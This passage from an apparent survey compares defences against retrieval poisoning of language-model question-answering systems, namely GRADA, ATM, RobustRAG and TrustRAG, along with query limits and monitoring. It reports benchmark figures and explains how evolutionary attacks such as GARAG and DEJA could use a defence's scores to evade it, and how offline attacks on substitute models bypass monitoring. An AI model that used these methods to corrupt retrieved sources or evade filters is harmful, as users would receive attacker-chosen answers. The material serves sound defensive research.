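With GPT-3.5 as the reader and one PoisonedRAG passage per question, GRADA lowered the share of replies containing the attacker's answer from 55.7% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 46.5% to 8.5% on MS MARCO. Without the penalty, linking passages by word overlap alone lowered these rates only to 13.5% and 16.5%. This version lowered the rate on HotpotQA by only about 10 percentage points, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to questions that need several facts, whose supporting passages may have little in common.

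GRADA would probably do worse against passages evolved from genuine ones. GARAG changes only the spelling of some words, so the result should still resemble other passages on the subject. If the clean original is also among the ten, the two near-copies would have a strong link and could raise each other's rank. Several similar adversarial passages could do the same, but Zheng and colleagues tested only one at a time.

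### Training the reader against an attacker

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, train the reader and an attacking language model in alternation. The attacker writes several false passages for a question, and the reader's probability for the correct answer shows which are most misleading. The attacker learns to prefer passages that make the correct answer less likely, which is also one of GARAG's two objectives. The reader then trains on a shuffled list of genuine and false passages with the loss

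L = −log p(a | q, D′) + αK.

Here, a is the correct answer, D′ is the list with false passages, and K measures how much the reader's predictions differ between this list and the clean one. The first term rewards the correct answer, and the second rewards ignoring the false passages.

In the test, Llama 2 7B received five retrieved passages and five fabricated by another model. The table shows exact match (EM) after each round of adversarial training.

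| Question set | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.3 | 49.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| WebQuestions | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| PopQA (not used in training) | 34.1 | 42.1 | 37.6 | 40.2 |

Training helped on all four sets, but the gain was small on two of them, and on PopQA the second round undid more than half of the first round's improvement. The trained reader also improved on passages fabricated by two larger models, so it had not merely learned the style of the model it was trained with.

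ATM's attacker adapts to the reader during training, but the final test uses passages that nobody optimised against the finished reader, so a new search might find weaknesses that the training missed. The attacker also writes false claims rather than spelling errors or reasons for doubt, and Junda Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the training's benefits extend to GARAG or DEJA.

### RobustRAG's separate answers

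*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which limits how much any one passage can influence the answer. In its basic form, the reader answers from each passage separately, and a fixed rule combines the answers.

Suppose the question about the Forth Bridge is multiple choice and the system retrieves five passages. An attacker inserts one corrupted passage, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one and leaves four. If three of these support 1890 and one supports 1882, the corrupted passage can at most change the vote from 3–1 to 3–2, so 1890 wins whatever the passage contains. If two support 1890, one supports 1882 and one supports 1887, the attacker can force a tie, so 1890 is not guaranteed to win. With k′ corrupted passages, the leading answer is safe if it is ahead by more than k′ votes among the remaining genuine passages.

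An attacker who alters a passage, as in GARAG, can choose which of the five to corrupt, and so can move one vote from the leading answer to a rival. A 4–1 lead survives this as 3–2, but a 3–1–1 lead can become a 2–2–1 tie. Xiang and colleagues extend their method to this case.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "1890" and "it opened in March 1890". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each reply, counts each keyword once per reply, and has the reader answer again using only the frequent keywords. To certify an answer, a program works out which keywords an attacker could add to or keep off the list of frequent ones, generates the reader's answer for every combination, and checks that all these answers are correct.

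The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages, one of them corrupted, and 100 questions per set. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news.

| Task | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

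A certified accuracy of 31% means that for 31 of the 100 questions, the answer stays correct regardless of the corrupted passage's text or rank. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the same system with PoisonedRAG, accuracy was 55%. A better attack might lower that figure, but not below 31%.

The certificate assumes that the attacker controls at most a fixed number of the retrieved passages and that the reader always gives the same reply to the same input. It also needs enough genuine passages that independently support the answer. With five of the ten passages corrupted, certified accuracy was zero. Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question and found RobustRAG ineffective. Their attack exceeds the certificate's limit, so this result does not contradict it. The calculation also requires the correct answer and the clean passages, so an operator can run it on test questions but cannot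 certify replies to live ones.

Papers disagree about how much RobustRAG reduces clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues found a loss of at most 7 percentage points in question answering. Zhou and colleagues, who tested the keyword version, found much larger losses. With Mistral Nemo on HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 78% for the undefended system to 54%. HotpotQA questions often require a fact from each of two passages, which a model that reads only one passage at a time cannot combine. That does not easily explain the drop from 76% to 45% for GPT-4o on Natural Questions, so differences in implementation may also have contributed. The two papers also disagree about speed. Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG takes 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system, while Zhou and colleagues report 11 to 12 times.

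### Fixed tests and adaptive searches

A test on fixed adversarial passages measures how often a defence stops those passages, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a filter blocks 95% of the passages that would mislead the model, and its decisions are independent, at least one of 20 such passages gets through about 64% of the time.

A search can do better than such blind trials if it can use a graded score from the defence. TrustRAG, GRADA and Levi's detector all compute numbers that an attacker with a copy of the defence could add to the fitness function. GARAG could treat the defence's score as a third objective, and crossover might combine changes that evade the filter with others that mislead the reader. The extra objective also makes the attacker's task harder, because a passage that passes the filter may no longer mislead the reader. Measuring how much protection remains requires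 running the search with the defence in place.

Xiang and colleagues justify certification by noting that stronger adaptive attacks have repeatedly overturned claims of robustness. Their certificate covers every possible text in the corrupted passage, including any that a genetic algorithm, a beam search or a human writer could produce. A better search can break the guarantee only by violating one of its assumptions, for example by getting more corrupted passages retrieved than the certificate allows for.

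The table shows which attacks researchers have used to test each defence.

| Defence | Attacks in the tests | Evolved text? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar checker | GARAG | Yes |
| Perplexity filter, rewording, answer checks | DEJA | Yes |
| Warning to the agent | CREO | Yes |
| Levi's detector | PoisonedRAG | No |
| TrustRAG | PoisonedRAG, planted instructions, jamming, CamoDocs and others | No |
| GRADA | PoisonedRAG, planted instructions, Phantom | No |
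| ATM | False passages by language models | No |
| RobustRAG | PoisonedRAG, planted instructions, CamoDocs | No, but the certificate covers any text |

The jamming attack uses a search, but it keeps only one candidate at a time. Even tests on evolved text are not necessarily adaptive. Cho and colleagues' search, for example, did not account for the grammar checker, whereas later strategies in CREO evolved against agents that already had a warning.

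### Query limits and monitoring

Every evolutionary attack must evaluate many candidates, so an operator could try to make evaluation slow or easy to notice. With a limit of 100 questions a day, a full GARAG run would take three to six days for one passage, and the jamming attack would take about 50 days. DEJA needs far fewer evaluations and could finish within a day. An attacker can also get around the limit by spreading the questions over several accounts.

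Limiting changes to the corpus may work better, because an attacker without a copy of the system has to get each candidate indexed before testing it. If the operator updates the index once a day and the attacker tests one version at a time, even DEJA's search would take weeks. The operator could also look for a document that changes repeatedly while users keep asking the same question, a pattern that should be rare in normal use. Withholding similarity scores and answer probabilities would also hinder searches such as GARAG's.

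None of these measures affects an attacker who searches on a copy of the system or on substitute models and submits only the finished passage. The attack then depends on how well the passage transfers to the target system. DIGA's and HotFlip's passages rarely worked on other retrievers, so query limits could help against such attacks by forcing the attacker to rely on a weak substitute.

Other attacks, including DEJA, transfer much better. Jung and colleagues prepared their passages using one public retriever and tested them on three others, including a proprietary one from OpenAI. Average success across seven defences was 61%, 51% and 41% on the three retrievers, and even with TrustRAG it was 21 to 29%. An attacker who can prepare passages this way needs no queries to the target, so a query limit would not stop the attack and monitoring would have no search to detect.
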